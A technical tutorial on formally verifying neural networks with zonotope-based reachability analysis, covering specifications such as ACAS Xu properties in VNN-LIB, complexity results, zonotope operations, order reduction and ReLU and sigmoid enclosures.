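# Verifying neural networks with zonotopes, and using their latent space to do it faster

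## What is to be proved and how it is written down

Neural network verification is the task of proving mathematically that a trained neural network gives acceptable outputs for every input in some range. The range normally contains infinitely many inputs, so testing examples one by one cannot complete the proof. One large family of methods, reachability analysis, passes the whole range through the network at once as a geometric set and checks whether the resulting set touches any forbidden output. A zonotope, one of the standard shapes for this work, is the set of all points reached by starting at a centre point and adding a list of vectors, each multiplied by some number between −1 and 1. In *Out of the Shadows*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025) reuse those multipliers, whose space they call a latent space, to carry the forbidden outputs back to the input side and discard inputs that provably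 cannot reach them. All of this requires a written specification of which inputs count and which outputs are forbidden, and the proof shows only that the network meets that specification.

### A network as a formula, and a fault that tests miss

A feed-forward network computes its output through a fixed sequence of layers. Let h₀ = x be the input. A linear layer computes hₖ = Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ, where the weight matrix Wₖ and bias vector bₖ are fixed by training. An activation layer applies the same nonlinear function to each entry of its input. The two kinds of layer alternate, and the last layer gives the network's output y = Φ(x). Most verification work uses the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), as the activation function. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

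Each ReLU neuron therefore works as a switch, as Goubault and Putot describe it in their lecture course, *Abstraction-based verification of neural networks*. Once every switch is fixed as on or off, the whole network reduces to a single linear formula. A network with N neurons has up to 2^N such settings, each with its own formula, and a fault can occur in any of them.

Three neurons are enough to show the trouble. Take one input x between 0 and 1 and the network

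y = 0.5 − 1000·ReLU(x − 0.504) + 2000·ReLU(x − 0.505) − 1000·ReLU(x − 0.506),

where a positive y means one class and a negative y the other. The output is 0.5 almost everywhere. Between 0.504 and 0.506 it dips, reaching −0.5 at x = 0.505, so a change of a thousandth in the input flips the class. A tester who tries 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1 gets 0.5 all 101 times. A thousand random points do somewhat better, but they still have about a 37% chance of missing the bad stretch, which is only 0.001 wide. The weights here are contrived, of course. A trained network has many more pieces in many more dimensions, though, and nobody knows in advance where its dips are.

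Real networks show this effect. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested five arbitrarily chosen inputs to a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. At two of them, shifting each input coordinate by at most 0.05 could change the network's advice. At the other three, they proved that even shifts of up to 0.1 could not. Earlier work to certify the same system had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues consider this insufficient for a network that is continuous in its inputs, because a fault can lie between any two simulated points.

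### The problem and its three verdicts

The formal statement needs two sets. The input set X contains all inputs for which the property must hold. The unsafe set U contains the forbidden outputs, as a polytope {y : Ay ≤ b}: each row of the matrix A, with the matching entry of b, is one linear inequality, and an output is unsafe when it satisfies all of them. Write Φ(X) for the set of every output that the network produces on X. The task, in the form Koller and colleagues give it, is either to prove

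Φ(X) ∩ U = ∅

or to find an input x in X such that Φ(x) lies in U.

For any given network, either the property holds or a counterexample exists, but a verifier may fail to establish which. It returns "verified" when it has a proof, "falsified" when it has a counterexample, and "unknown" when it runs out of time or its calculation is too coarse to decide. A verifier is sound if it never returns "verified" for an unsafe network. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns "verified" or "falsified". Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. Testing can falsify a property by finding a counterexample, but it can never verify that the property holds.

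The field's annual competition penalizes wrong answers but not missing ones. Under the scoring described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct proof or counterexample earns ten points, "unknown" earns zero, and an incorrect result loses 150.

Reachability analysis verifies a network by computing an enclosure, a set that certainly contains Φ(X) and usually some extra points. If the enclosure does not intersect U, neither does Φ(X). If it does intersect U, the intersection may contain only extra points, so the verdict is "unknown". Goubault and Putot give an example small enough to work through by hand. The first layer computes s = x₁ + x₂ and d = x₁ − x₂, ReLU acts on both, and the last layer outputs o₁ = s + d and o₂ = s − d. The network chooses class 1 when o₁ ≥ o₂. Let the input set be all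 points within 0.1 of (1, 0) in each coordinate.

Interval arithmetic puts s and d between 0.8 and 1.2. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the outputs satisfy o₁ ∈ [1.6, 2.4] and o₂ ∈ [−0.4, 0.4]. Every possible o₁ exceeds every possible o₂, so a few additions are enough to prove o₁ > o₂ for infinitely many inputs.

If the range is widened to 0.3, the same steps give s and d between 0.4 and 1.6, then o₁ ∈ [0.8, 3.2] and o₂ ∈ [−1.2, 1.2]. These intervals overlap, so the verdict is "unknown", but the property still holds because o₁ − o₂ = 2d, which is at least 0.8. The intervals don't record that both outputs depend on the same s and d, so they allow pairs of output values that no input produces. A zonotope keeps this dependence, which is much of the reason for using one.

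Complete methods avoid an "unknown" result by working through the on and off settings of the ReLU neurons. Reluplex, developed by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex algorithm for linear constraints to handle ReLU directly, and splits a neuron into its on and off cases only when necessary. Katz and colleagues prove the procedure sound and complete in exact arithmetic, but their program used floating-point numbers and they did not claim full soundness for it.

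### Why no method is fast on every network

For ReLU networks, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. No known algorithm is fast on every instance of such a problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Katz and colleagues turn 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables (or their negations) by "or", and solving it means finding an assignment that makes every clause true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 when at least one of the three is true and 0 when none is. The negation of q is 1 − q. The network adds up the n clause outputs, and the sum is n exactly when every clause is true. A fast method for deciding whether the network can output n would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

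The original proof had gaps. Network inputs are real numbers, so the construction must force them close to 0 or 1. To do this, it requires ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, but x = 0.5 gives 0, which passes. (Requiring ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) to equal ½ does work, because only 0 and 1 satisfy it.) *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired this half of the argument and also the other half, which has to show that every unsafe network has a counterexample short enough to write down and check. The repair to that second half is to guess the setting of each switch rather than the input. This leaves a linear program, which can be solved quickly and has short solutions.

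So the hard part is the pattern of switches. Sälzer and Lange conclude that the problem takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed bound, however many linear neurons the network has. Simplifying the network's shape helps much less. They show that the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer and a single output, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves NP-completeness for networks only four neurons wide. The problem can be harder still for other kinds of network. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) lists a PSPACE-hardness result for quantised networks, whose numbers have only a few bits, and an undecidability result for some graph neural networks.

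Running the network once on a counterexample is enough to check it, but a proof that no counterexample exists may have no comparably short certificate, and the checker may have to retrace a long case analysis.

Any complete verifier therefore probably takes exponential time on some inputs. The collision-avoidance networks have 300 ReLU neurons each, so trying every combination of on and off would mean about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases per network. Actual runs involve far fewer. On one property, Reluplex needed 52,080 splits over 42 networks and just under eight hours in total. Katz and colleagues often saw that after splits on about a tenth of the neurons, the computed bounds determined whether each of the others was on or off.

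Proofs can take much longer for larger input sets. At one of the five test points, proving that the advice stays constant took 6 seconds for shifts of up to 0.01 and 14,560 seconds for shifts of up to 0.1. This is probably because a larger set leaves more neurons unstable, meaning that their inputs can be either negative or positive within the set, and only unstable neurons need a case split. Shrinking the input set before splitting should therefore reduce the number of case splits and the time spent on them.

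### A picture and an aircraft

The most common property to verify is local robustness. For an image x\* with correct label t, the input set contains every image whose pixels each differ from those of x\* by at most ε, which is a box with one dimension per pixel. A classifier with ten classes computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The network is robust on the box if y_t, the score for class t, is the highest for every image in the box.

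The unsafe set is the negation of that condition. The picture is misclassified as soon as *some* wrong class j reaches y_j ≥ y_t. For a single j this is one inequality, y_t − y_j ≤ 0, so A has one row, with 1 in position t and −1 in position j, and b = 0. The nine wrong classes give nine unsafe polytopes, joined by "or", which the verifier can check one at a time. The overall result is "verified" only if all nine checks return "verified", and "falsified" if any check finds a counterexample.

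Joining the nine inequalities by "and" produces a legal query with a much weaker meaning. It forbids only outputs in which every wrong class ties with or beats the right one. Suppose the right class scores 4, one wrong class scores 5 and the other eight score 1. The network has misclassified the image, but the output satisfies only one of the nine inequalities, so the query does not forbid it. A verifier can therefore correctly return "verified" for this query even if the classifier fails in this way on every image in the box.

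The best-known safety property with physical units comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its logic was originally a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Certified avionics hardware has little memory, so the developers explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks, which fit in under 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Its five inputs are the distance and angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to one's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. It has six hidden layers and five outputs, which score the advisories "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right". The advisory with the *lowest* score is chosen, so inequalities copied from an image classifier must be reversed.

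Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. The third requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and closing. An output is unsafe if that advisory has the lowest score, meaning its score is at most each of the other four. This time the inequalities are joined by "and", so they form one polytope with four rows. Reluplex verified the property on all 42 networks to which it applies. The fifth property requires the network to advise "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Its negation is that some other advisory scores at least as low, so the inequalities are again joined by "or".

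### The two files a verifier reads

Verification tools take the network and the property in separate files. The network comes in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a general format that stores a model as a graph of operations. The property comes in VNN-LIB, a small text language of declarations and inequalities. VNN-COMP has required both since 2021. In the current version of VNN-LIB, the core of the third ACAS Xu property looks like this:

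```
(declare-network acas
  (declare-input  X real [1,5])
  (declare-output Y real [1,5]))

(assert (and (>= X[0,0] 1500.0) (<= X[0,0] 1800.0)))    ; distance, feet
(assert (and (>= X[0,1] -0.06)  (<= X[0,1] 0.06)))      ; angle to intruder
(assert (and (>= X[0,2] 3.10)   (<= X[0,2] 3.141593)))  ; intruder's heading
(assert (and (>= X[0,3] 980.0)  (<= X[0,3] 1200.0)))    ; own speed, ft/s
(assert (and (>= X[0,4] 960.0)  (<= X[0,4] 1200.0)))    ; intruder's speed

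(assert (and (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,1]) (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,2])
             (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,3]) (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,4])))    ; clear of conflict wins
```

The original definition gives no upper limit for the speeds. The 1,200 here comes from the other properties on the same list.

The file describes a counterexample to the property. If the solver finds values that satisfy every assertion, it returns "sat", which means the network violates the property. "Unsat" means the property holds. A user who asserts the desired behaviour instead gets reversed verdicts.

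Version 1.0 of the language allowed one network with one input and one output, and it had no formal grammar. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, report that solvers had drifted into incompatible dialects of it. Version 2.0, which Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced in December 2025, has a grammar, a type system and an exact mathematical meaning for every query. It can also express properties that 1.0 could not:

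- A network may have several inputs and outputs, for instance an image with its metadata going in and a bounding box with class scores coming out.
- A query may constrain the values at a hidden layer.
- A query may involve several networks, and may declare two of them identical, or alike in structure with different weights.

The last of these matters most for what people can prove. Local robustness covers only inputs close to one picture. Global robustness, the claim that any two sufficiently similar inputs get similar outputs, requires two copies of the network. Comparing a network with its retrained or quantised successor also requires two networks. Under 1.0, users first merged the models into a single ONNX file. Roy and colleagues object that the file being verified was then no longer the one in use, and that the solver could not reuse bounds from one copy for the other. Such proofs still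 take a lot of computation under the new notation, because two copies have twice as many switches. In 2017 Katz and colleagues could prove global robustness only for small networks.

Networks run in floating-point arithmetic, but many solvers assume exact real arithmetic. VNN-LIB 2.0 resolves this ambiguity by having the person writing a query name the numeric type. Writing `real`, as above, explicitly permits the solver to use exact arithmetic and accepts the rounding risk. VNN-LIB also depends on ONNX, which has no formal semantics. Roy and colleagues therefore list what a model format must supply and define VNN-LIB relative to that list, so that a new ONNX release changes the supplied part but not the query language.

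Adoption of 2.0 has been quick. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 came with a 2.0 version, and that the tools handled most of these, using 1.0 when they met a construct they did not support.

### Sound proofs of the wrong statement

Verification cannot show whether the property itself is the right one. The second ACAS Xu property requires that "clear of conflict" never be the *worst* advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks it checked. The behaviour turned out to be acceptable and the property wrong, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away.

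An error in the other direction is more dangerous, because the verdict is then a reassuring "verified". Forgotten input normalisation is a common cause. Image files store pixel values from 0 to 255, but many networks expect values that have been divided by 255, shifted by a mean and divided by a standard deviation. A tolerance of 8 grey levels becomes about 0.031 after division by 255 and, with a standard deviation of 0.25, about 0.125 after full normalisation. A query that applies 0.031 to fully normalised inputs therefore covers only a quarter of the intended range in every pixel. The ACAS Xu query above carries the same risk because it is in feet and radians, which makes sense only if the network file does its own scaling. It is safer to build the scaling into the file as a first linear layer. Doing so also allows a simple check of whether the centre of the box, when run through the file,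 gives the expected answer.

A box that lets every pixel change by up to ε models sensor noise reasonably well. It leaves out a one-pixel shift of the whole picture, which can turn black into white along every edge, and a sticker on a road sign, which changes a few pixels completely. Raising ε enough to include such images also lets in pure noise, for which no classifier could keep the label. One response is to define the input set with an image generator or a text embedding.

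Even the third ACAS Xu property has a gap of this kind. Headings run from −π to π, so 3.12 and −3.12 both describe an intruder coming almost straight at the aircraft, but angled slightly to opposite sides. The property includes only headings of 3.10 and above, so none of the 42 proofs covers the mirror-image encounters. Covering them requires a second box, joined to the first by "or".

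## Zonotopes and how they pass through linear layers

A zonotope expresses every neuron in a layer in terms of the same list of unknowns, which is how it keeps the dependence that intervals lose. In n dimensions it consists of a centre c, which is a vector of n numbers, and a matrix G with n rows and q columns. The set is

Z = {c + Gβ : β ∈ [−1, 1]^q}.

The columns of G are the generators, and the q entries of β are the coefficients, which vary independently between −1 and 1. A zonotope is a box when G is diagonal. If each pixel of an image x\* may change by up to ε, the centre is x\* and G = εI, so there is one generator per pixel.

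### The shadow of a cube

Stolfi and de Figueiredo (2003), in *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic*, give an example with two quantities and four coefficients:

x = 20 − 4β₁ + 2β₃ + 3β₄

y = 10 − 2β₁ + β₂ − β₄

Taken alone, x lies between 11 and 29 and y between 6 and 14, which gives a rectangle with an area of 144. But β₁ moves x and y in the same direction, and β₄ moves them in opposite directions, so some corners of the rectangle are out of reach. The pairs (x, y) that the formulas allow fill an eight-sided polygon with an area of 100. Each generator contributes one pair of parallel sides. Every zonotope is convex and symmetric about its centre in this way, which rules out a triangle, for instance. (Constrained zonotopes lift that restriction, at a cost.)

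A zonotope is also the projection of a cube. The vector β ranges over a q-dimensional cube, and the formula c + Gβ maps that cube into the space of neuron values. The polygon above is a four-dimensional cube projected onto a plane. Eight of the cube's 16 corners land on the corners of the polygon, and the other eight land inside it. In high dimensions, listing the corners is impractical. The box around an image of 784 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, but a centre and 784 generators describe it completely.

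The cube picture is useful because the cube can stay fixed while the projection changes from layer to layer. This relies on an invariant stated by Stolfi and de Figueiredo, that for any one calculation, a single choice of coefficients makes every formula give the true value. One point of the cube therefore represents an input together with the hidden values and output it leads to. The cube is the latent space that Koller and colleagues use.

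### Four operations

**The affine map.** Suppose x = c + Gβ and the layer computes Wx + b. Substituting gives

W(c + Gβ) + b = (Wc + b) + (WG)β.

The result is a zonotope with centre Wc + b and generators WG, and β is unchanged. Since the equation holds for every β, the new zonotope contains exactly the layer's outputs for inputs in the original one. Boxes lack this property because a rotated box is generally not a box. Computing WG applies the layer's weights to each generator, so passing a zonotope with q generators through a linear layer takes about as much work as running the layer on q + 1 ordinary inputs.

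All this assumes exact arithmetic. To make a floating-point version safe, Stolfi and de Figueiredo add a new generator large enough to cover the total rounding error. Rounding each entry of WG outwards would not make it safe, because other formulas share the same coefficients, and an error in either direction changes how two quantities vary together.

**Adding an interval.** An activation function such as ReLU is not affine, so enclosing it leaves an error that the verifier knows only to lie in some interval [l, u], with one lower and one upper limit per neuron. Adding that interval moves the centre to c + (l + u)/2 and extends the generator matrix to

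[G diag((u − l)/2)].

Each neuron with a non-zero error gets a new column and a new coefficient. The actual error depends on the old coefficients, but the new coefficient varies freely, so this step loses some information.

**Bounds.** Neuron i has the value cᵢ + Gᵢ₁β₁ + … + Gᵢ_qβ_q. It is largest when each coefficient is 1 or −1 to match the sign of its entry, and smallest when all the signs are reversed. The neuron's range is therefore

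cᵢ ± (|Gᵢ₁| + … + |Gᵢ_q|),

and it reaches both ends. Computing this for all n neurons takes a number of steps proportional to nq, as Rego, Raffo and colleagues (2019) note in *Guaranteed methods based on constrained zonotopes for set-valued state estimation*.

**The test against a half-space.** Each row of the unsafe set is an inequality a·y ≤ b. Over the zonotope, a·y equals a·c + (aG)β, which has the same form as a single neuron, so its smallest value is a·c minus the sum of the absolute values of aG's entries. If that value exceeds b, no point of the zonotope satisfies the inequality. An unsafe output must satisfy every row, so one such row proves that the zonotope avoids the whole unsafe set.

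For an unsafe set with a single row, such as "class j scores at least as high as the correct class", the test determines exactly whether the zonotope and the unsafe set meet. With several rows, it can fail to prove safety even when they don't meet. For example, suppose the zonotope is the line segment of points (t, t) with t between −1 and 1, and an output is unsafe when y₁ ≥ 0.5 and y₂ ≤ −0.5. No point on the segment satisfies both inequalities, but some points satisfy the first and others the second, so neither row alone gives a proof. Solving a linear program over the coefficients would determine whether the sets meet, but it takes much longer than a matrix product.

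### What the shared coefficients buy

Suppose two neurons each hold a copy of x, which lies between −1 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. Interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1] − [−1, 1] = [−2, 2] because it treats the two values as unrelated. A zonotope represents the pair with centre (0, 0) and a single generator (1, 1). The subtraction weights (1, −1) map the centre to 0 and the generator to 1 − 1 = 0, so the output is exactly 0.

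Partial cancellation is common throughout a trained network, even though the network seldom subtracts a number from itself, because all the neurons in a layer are weighted sums of the same neurons in the layer before. The zonotope calculation adds the signed contributions of each coefficient and takes absolute values only at the end, while interval arithmetic takes them at every layer.

The problem remains with smaller boxes. Stolfi and de Figueiredo compute x(10 − x) for x between 3 and 5, and interval arithmetic returns a range five times as wide as the true one. For x between 3.9 and 4.1, the returned range is much narrower but still five times too wide. When one calculation feeds the next, these factors tend to multiply.

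Zonotopes can verify the network from Goubault and Putot's lecture on which intervals failed. Its inputs lie within 0.3 of (1, 0), so the first layer produces s = 1 + 0.3β₁ + 0.3β₂ and d = 1 + 0.3β₁ − 0.3β₂. Both are always positive, so ReLU doesn't change them. The outputs are then o₁ = s + d = 2 + 0.6β₁ and o₂ = s − d = 0.6β₂. Since o₁ is at least 1.4 and o₂ is at most 0.6, the network always picks class 1. On this network, intervals prove the property for changes of up to 0.25. The purely linear zonotope calculation works up to 0.5, beyond which s and d can be negative and ReLU can change them.

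### A first layer, worked through

A small network from Koller and colleagues will serve as a running example. Its input zonotope has centre (0, 0) and generators I/√2, which is a square reaching about 0.707 from the origin along each axis. The first layer is

x ↦ (1/√2) [[1, −1], [1, 1]] x + (1, 0),

where the inner brackets are the rows of the matrix. It turns the plane by 45 degrees and shifts everything one unit to the right. By the rule for affine maps, the hidden set H₁ has centre (1, 0), and since 1/√2 times 1/√2 is ½, its generators are the columns of

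½ [[1, −1], [1, 1]].

The two neurons are h₁ = 1 + ½β₁ − ½β₂ and h₂ = ½β₁ + ½β₂. The absolute values of the entries in each row add up to 1, so h₁ lies in [0, 2] and h₂ in [−1, 1]. The ReLU that follows will leave the first neuron unchanged, but the second is unstable.

The set is a diamond with corners (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (1, −1). Its area is 2, the same as the input square's, and the smallest axis-aligned box around it has an area of 4. The point (2, 1) is in that box but not in the diamond, because reaching it would require β₁ = 2.

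The extra area can prevent us from proving a property that holds. Suppose the property forbids h₁ + h₂ ≥ 2.5. Adding the two formulas gives 1 + β₁, because β₂ cancels, so the sum never exceeds 2 and the property holds. The ranges alone give an upper bound of 2 + 1 = 3, which is too loose to prove the property.

### Where the method came from

Researchers in three fields arrived at zonotopes. In numerical analysis, the formulas above are called affine forms and the coefficients are called noise symbols. In *Affine Arithmetic*, de Figueiredo and Stolfi (2002) credit the method to Comba and Stolfi in 1993 and call it "zonotope arithmetic". Its early uses were in computer graphics, for example to find where two curved surfaces intersect.

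In control engineering, Antoine Girard used zonotopes in 2005 to bound the states that a linear system x′(t) = Ax(t) + u(t) can reach when its starting state and input u are uncertain. His algorithm divides time into steps and returns a sequence of sets that together contain every reachable state. JuliaReach's *A Reachability Algorithm* restates it as a worked example for a software library. Each step of the algorithm applies a linear map and then adds a set to cover the uncertainty, the same two operations that a network layer needs.

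In program analysis, a zonotope domain represents each variable as an affine form. Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot published one, called Taylor1+, in 2009. Fluctuat, a French analyser for C and Ada programs, uses zonotopes to study floating-point error. Goubault and Putot point out that a feed-forward neural network is straight-line code, so analysing one never requires finding a set that remains valid however many times a loop runs. Gehr and colleagues applied zonotopes to neural networks in 2018, in a verifier called AI2.

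### The price of generators

Linear layers leave the number of generators unchanged, but activation layers add up to one per neuron. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) uses a digit classifier with six hidden layers of 200 neurons each. Its activation function is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with no straight segments, so every neuron adds a generator. The input zonotope has one generator for each of the 784 pixels, so the zonotope after the last hidden layer has 784 + 1,200 = 1,984 generators.

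Its generator matrix holds about 400,000 numbers, or some 3 megabytes in double precision. But verifiers process many sets at once, and in a batch of 1,024, the largest that Koller and colleagues report, matrices of this size alone would take more than 3 of the 8 gigabytes on their laptop's graphics card. They save memory by storing only lower and upper bounds for input sets that are waiting to be processed, so generators take up space only during a pass through the network. Time grows faster than memory. Koller and colleagues bound the time for one pass by κq³, up to a constant factor, where κ is the number of layers and q the number of generators at the output.

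Order reduction replaces a zonotope with a larger one that has fewer generators. The order is the ratio ρ = q/n, and the user sets its maximum. Girard's method keeps some generators and encloses the rest in a box. To build the box, it sums the absolute values of those generators in each coordinate and uses the totals as the lengths of n new generators along the axes. This step enlarges the zonotope a lot if the replaced generators are diagonal, but not at all if they already lie along the axes.

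Scott's method picks n generators that span the space, writes each surplus generator as a combination of them, and stretches the chosen ones far enough to cover it. In Stolfi and de Figueiredo's example, the generators are (−4, −2), (0, 1), (2, 0) and (3, −1). Suppose the method picks the first and last. Then (0, 1) is −0.3 times the first plus −0.4 times the last, and (2, 0) is −0.2 times the first plus 0.4 times the last. The first therefore stretches by a factor of 1 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.5 and the last by 1 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.8.

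| Set | Generators | Area | Range of x | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 100 | 11 to 29 | 6 to 14 |
| Keep (−4, −2), box the other three | 3 | 112 | 11 to 29 | 6 to 14 |
| Box all four | 2 | 144 | 11 to 29 | 6 to 14 |
| Absorb the middle two | 2 | 108 | 8.6 to 31.4 | 5.2 to 14.8 |

Boxing preserves the range of each coordinate, while absorption here gives a smaller area but wider ranges. The better choice depends on what the next layer does to the set.

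Boxing does the most harm when the verifier repeats it. Eight of the 45-degree turns from the running example bring a square back to where it started. If the verifier draws a new box after every turn, the square grows by a factor of √2 each time and ends up 16 times as wide. *RAZeR* (Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner, 2026) calls this the wrapping effect. For each surplus generator g, its program compares how much boxing and absorption would add to the total width after the next linear map M, and chooses the one that adds less. Boxing adds the sum of the entries of |M||g|. Absorption adds the sum of the entries of |MG\*||v|, where G\* holds the n chosen generators and v expresses g in terms of them.

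Across eleven scenarios, the result was almost always tighter than that of the best single method, and computing it took about 10% more time on average. It did worse on two groups of problems, which Krsmanović and colleagues attribute to poor predictions of the next map. All eleven scenarios were dynamical systems, so we don't yet know how much a network verifier would gain. They also suggest replacing M with the matrix A of the unsafe set, which would keep the zonotope tight in the directions that the final test measures.

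Reduction also takes time. According to Rego and colleagues, removing k generators takes O(n²q + kqn) time, and the first term alone matches the time needed for a linear layer with n inputs and n outputs.

For a method that works backwards from outputs to inputs, losing the old coefficients matters more than the added area. Boxing the pair (x, x) replaces its generator (1, 1) with (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with a new coefficient, so x − x is again [−2, 2]. The input set's formula still uses the old coefficient, so limiting the new ones doesn't rule out any inputs. Absorption also loses the old coefficients, though this is harder to see. In the table's last row, the generator (−4, −2) keeps its direction, but its new coefficient is (β₁ − 0.3β₂ − 0.2β₃)/1.5, and fixing that value no longer determines β₁.

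A verifier that has to trace outputs back to inputs should therefore keep the input's generators and box only those that approximation errors have added. For the digit classifier, doing this after the last hidden layer would cut the number of generators from 1,984 to 984, of which 784 belong to the pixels.

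## Enclosing the activation functions

A linear layer turns one zonotope into another, but an activation function may not. In the running example, ReLU turns the diamond into a triangle, which is not a zonotope. A verifier therefore replaces the function with a straight line plus an interval that covers the difference between the line and the function. Applying the line and adding the interval both give zonotopes, so the calculation can continue.

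### The ReLU enclosure

The zonotope gives lower and upper bounds l and u on a neuron's input z. The neuron is stable if l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0. If l ≥ 0, the verifier keeps the neuron's centre and its row of the generator matrix, and if u ≤ 0, it sets both to zero. Both steps are exact and add no generators.

The unstable case is l < 0 < u. Choose a slope m between 0 and 1 and consider the error ReLU(z) − mz. For negative z the error is −mz, which shrinks to 0 as z rises to 0. For positive z it is (1 − m)z, which grows again. The smallest error is therefore 0, and the largest occurs at one of the two ends, where it is −ml or (1 − m)u. A steeper line increases the error at l and reduces it at u, so the interval is narrowest when the two are equal:

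−ml = (1 − m)u, which gives m = u/(u − l).

The error interval is then [0, −ul/(u − l)].

On a graph of output against input, this is the slope of the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u), and the enclosure is a parallelogram around the bent ReLU line. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) reaches the same slope by minimising the parallelogram's area. The two criteria agree because the parallelogram's width is fixed at u − l.

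The verifier multiplies the neuron's centre and generators by m, then adds the interval. Adding the interval shifts the centre up by −ul/(2(u − l)) and appends one new generator of the same size as the shift.

In the running example, h₁ lies in [0, 2] and is stable, while h₂ lies in [−1, 1]. The second neuron gets slope ½ and error interval [0, ½], so

y₁ = 1 + ½β₁ − ½β₂

y₂ = ¼ + ¼β₁ + ¼β₂ + ¼β₃.

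The output zonotope has centre (1, ¼), and its generators are the columns of ¼[[2, −2, 0], [1, 1, 1]], as Koller and colleagues also find. The true outputs fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0), which has an area of 1. The zonotope that encloses them is a hexagon with an area of 2.

Part of that hexagon lies below y₂ = 0, although ReLU never returns a negative number. For example, setting all three coefficients to −1 gives y₂ = −½. The input with β₁ = β₂ = −1 has h₂ = −1, so its true output is y₂ = 0, which requires β₃ = 1. The input always determines the new coefficient, by the formula β₃ = |β₁ + β₂| − 1. The coefficients that actual inputs produce therefore form a V-shaped sheet inside the three-dimensional cube of coefficients, but the zonotope is the projection of the whole cube.

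This slack can block a proof. Suppose the property forbids y₁ + y₂ ≥ 2.25. The true maximum is 2, so the property holds, but the enclosure allows values up to 2.5, so the verdict is "unknown". Forgetting to halve the error interval loosens the enclosure further. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) works through a network with the same diamond and uses 0.5 for both the shift and the new generator, where the formula gives 0.25. The result is still sound, but the upper bound on the same sum rises to 3.

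### How the slack grows with depth

Suppose the network applies ReLU to y₂ again, with nothing in between. The true value doesn't change, because it is already non-negative. But the verifier has a range of [−½, 1] for it, treats the neuron as unstable, and adds another error. Written in terms of h₂, the enclosure after one, two and three ReLUs is

½h₂ + [0, ½], then ⅓h₂ + [0, ⅔], then ¼h₂ + [0, ¾].

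The error widens while the part that still depends on the input shrinks. Each pass also costs a generator.

Plain interval arithmetic would have avoided this, because it puts the first ReLU's output in [0, 1], which makes the second ReLU stable. Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues therefore compute both kinds of bound and use the narrower range for each neuron (*Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification*, 2022). They prove that the resulting zonotope is strictly smaller whenever the interval box excludes part of the old one. They can't just cut the zonotope off at zero, because the remaining piece is generally not a zonotope.

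In an ordinary network, the weights between ReLUs scale old errors and mix them into every neuron of the next layer. Wider ranges then produce proportionally wider errors, since a range of [−r, r] gives a new error interval of width r/2. More neurons also have ranges that include both negative and positive values. A proof that succeeds comfortably at one tolerance can therefore fail at a slightly larger one. On a digit classifier with 34,688 hidden units, Singh and colleagues verified 97% of the test properties when each pixel could change by 0.1, 79% at 0.2 and 37% at 0.3, while the average time rose from 5 to 17 seconds.

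### Other slopes

Any slope m from 0 to 1 gives a sound enclosure if the error interval runs from 0 to the larger of −ml and (1 − m)u. The table shows three choices of slope for the second neuron of the running example.

| Slope | Error interval | Lowest y₂ | Highest y₁ + y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 1] | 0 | 3 |
| ½ | [0, ½] | −½ | 2.5 |
| 1 | [0, 1] | −1 | 3 |
| True network | none | 0 | 2 |

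Slope 0 removes the impossible negative values, which helps if the property concerns y₂ alone. But it also makes y₂ independent of β₁ and β₂, so the bound on the sum is looser, and a method that works back from outputs to inputs gets no information from this neuron. Slope 1 is exact wherever the neuron is on, so it suits neurons that are off for only a small part of the input set. The narrowest parallelogram is a sensible default, but not the best choice for every property.

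### Sigmoid and tanh

The same construction works for any activation function that acts on each neuron separately. The verifier picks a slope m and finds the smallest and largest values of f(z) − mz between l and u. For a smooth function, these occur at l, at u, or where the curve has slope m. *PaRoT* (2020) uses this to build enclosures for several functions. The exponential has slope m at z = ln m, and the sigmoid has slope m at two points, which are found by solving a quadratic equation.

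For sigmoid and tanh, Singh and colleagues avoid the search. The slope of each curve rises and then falls, so on any interval it is smallest at one end. They take m to be the smaller of the two end slopes. The curve is then at least as steep as the line throughout the interval, so the error f(z) − mz never decreases and ranges from f(l) − ml to f(u) − mu.

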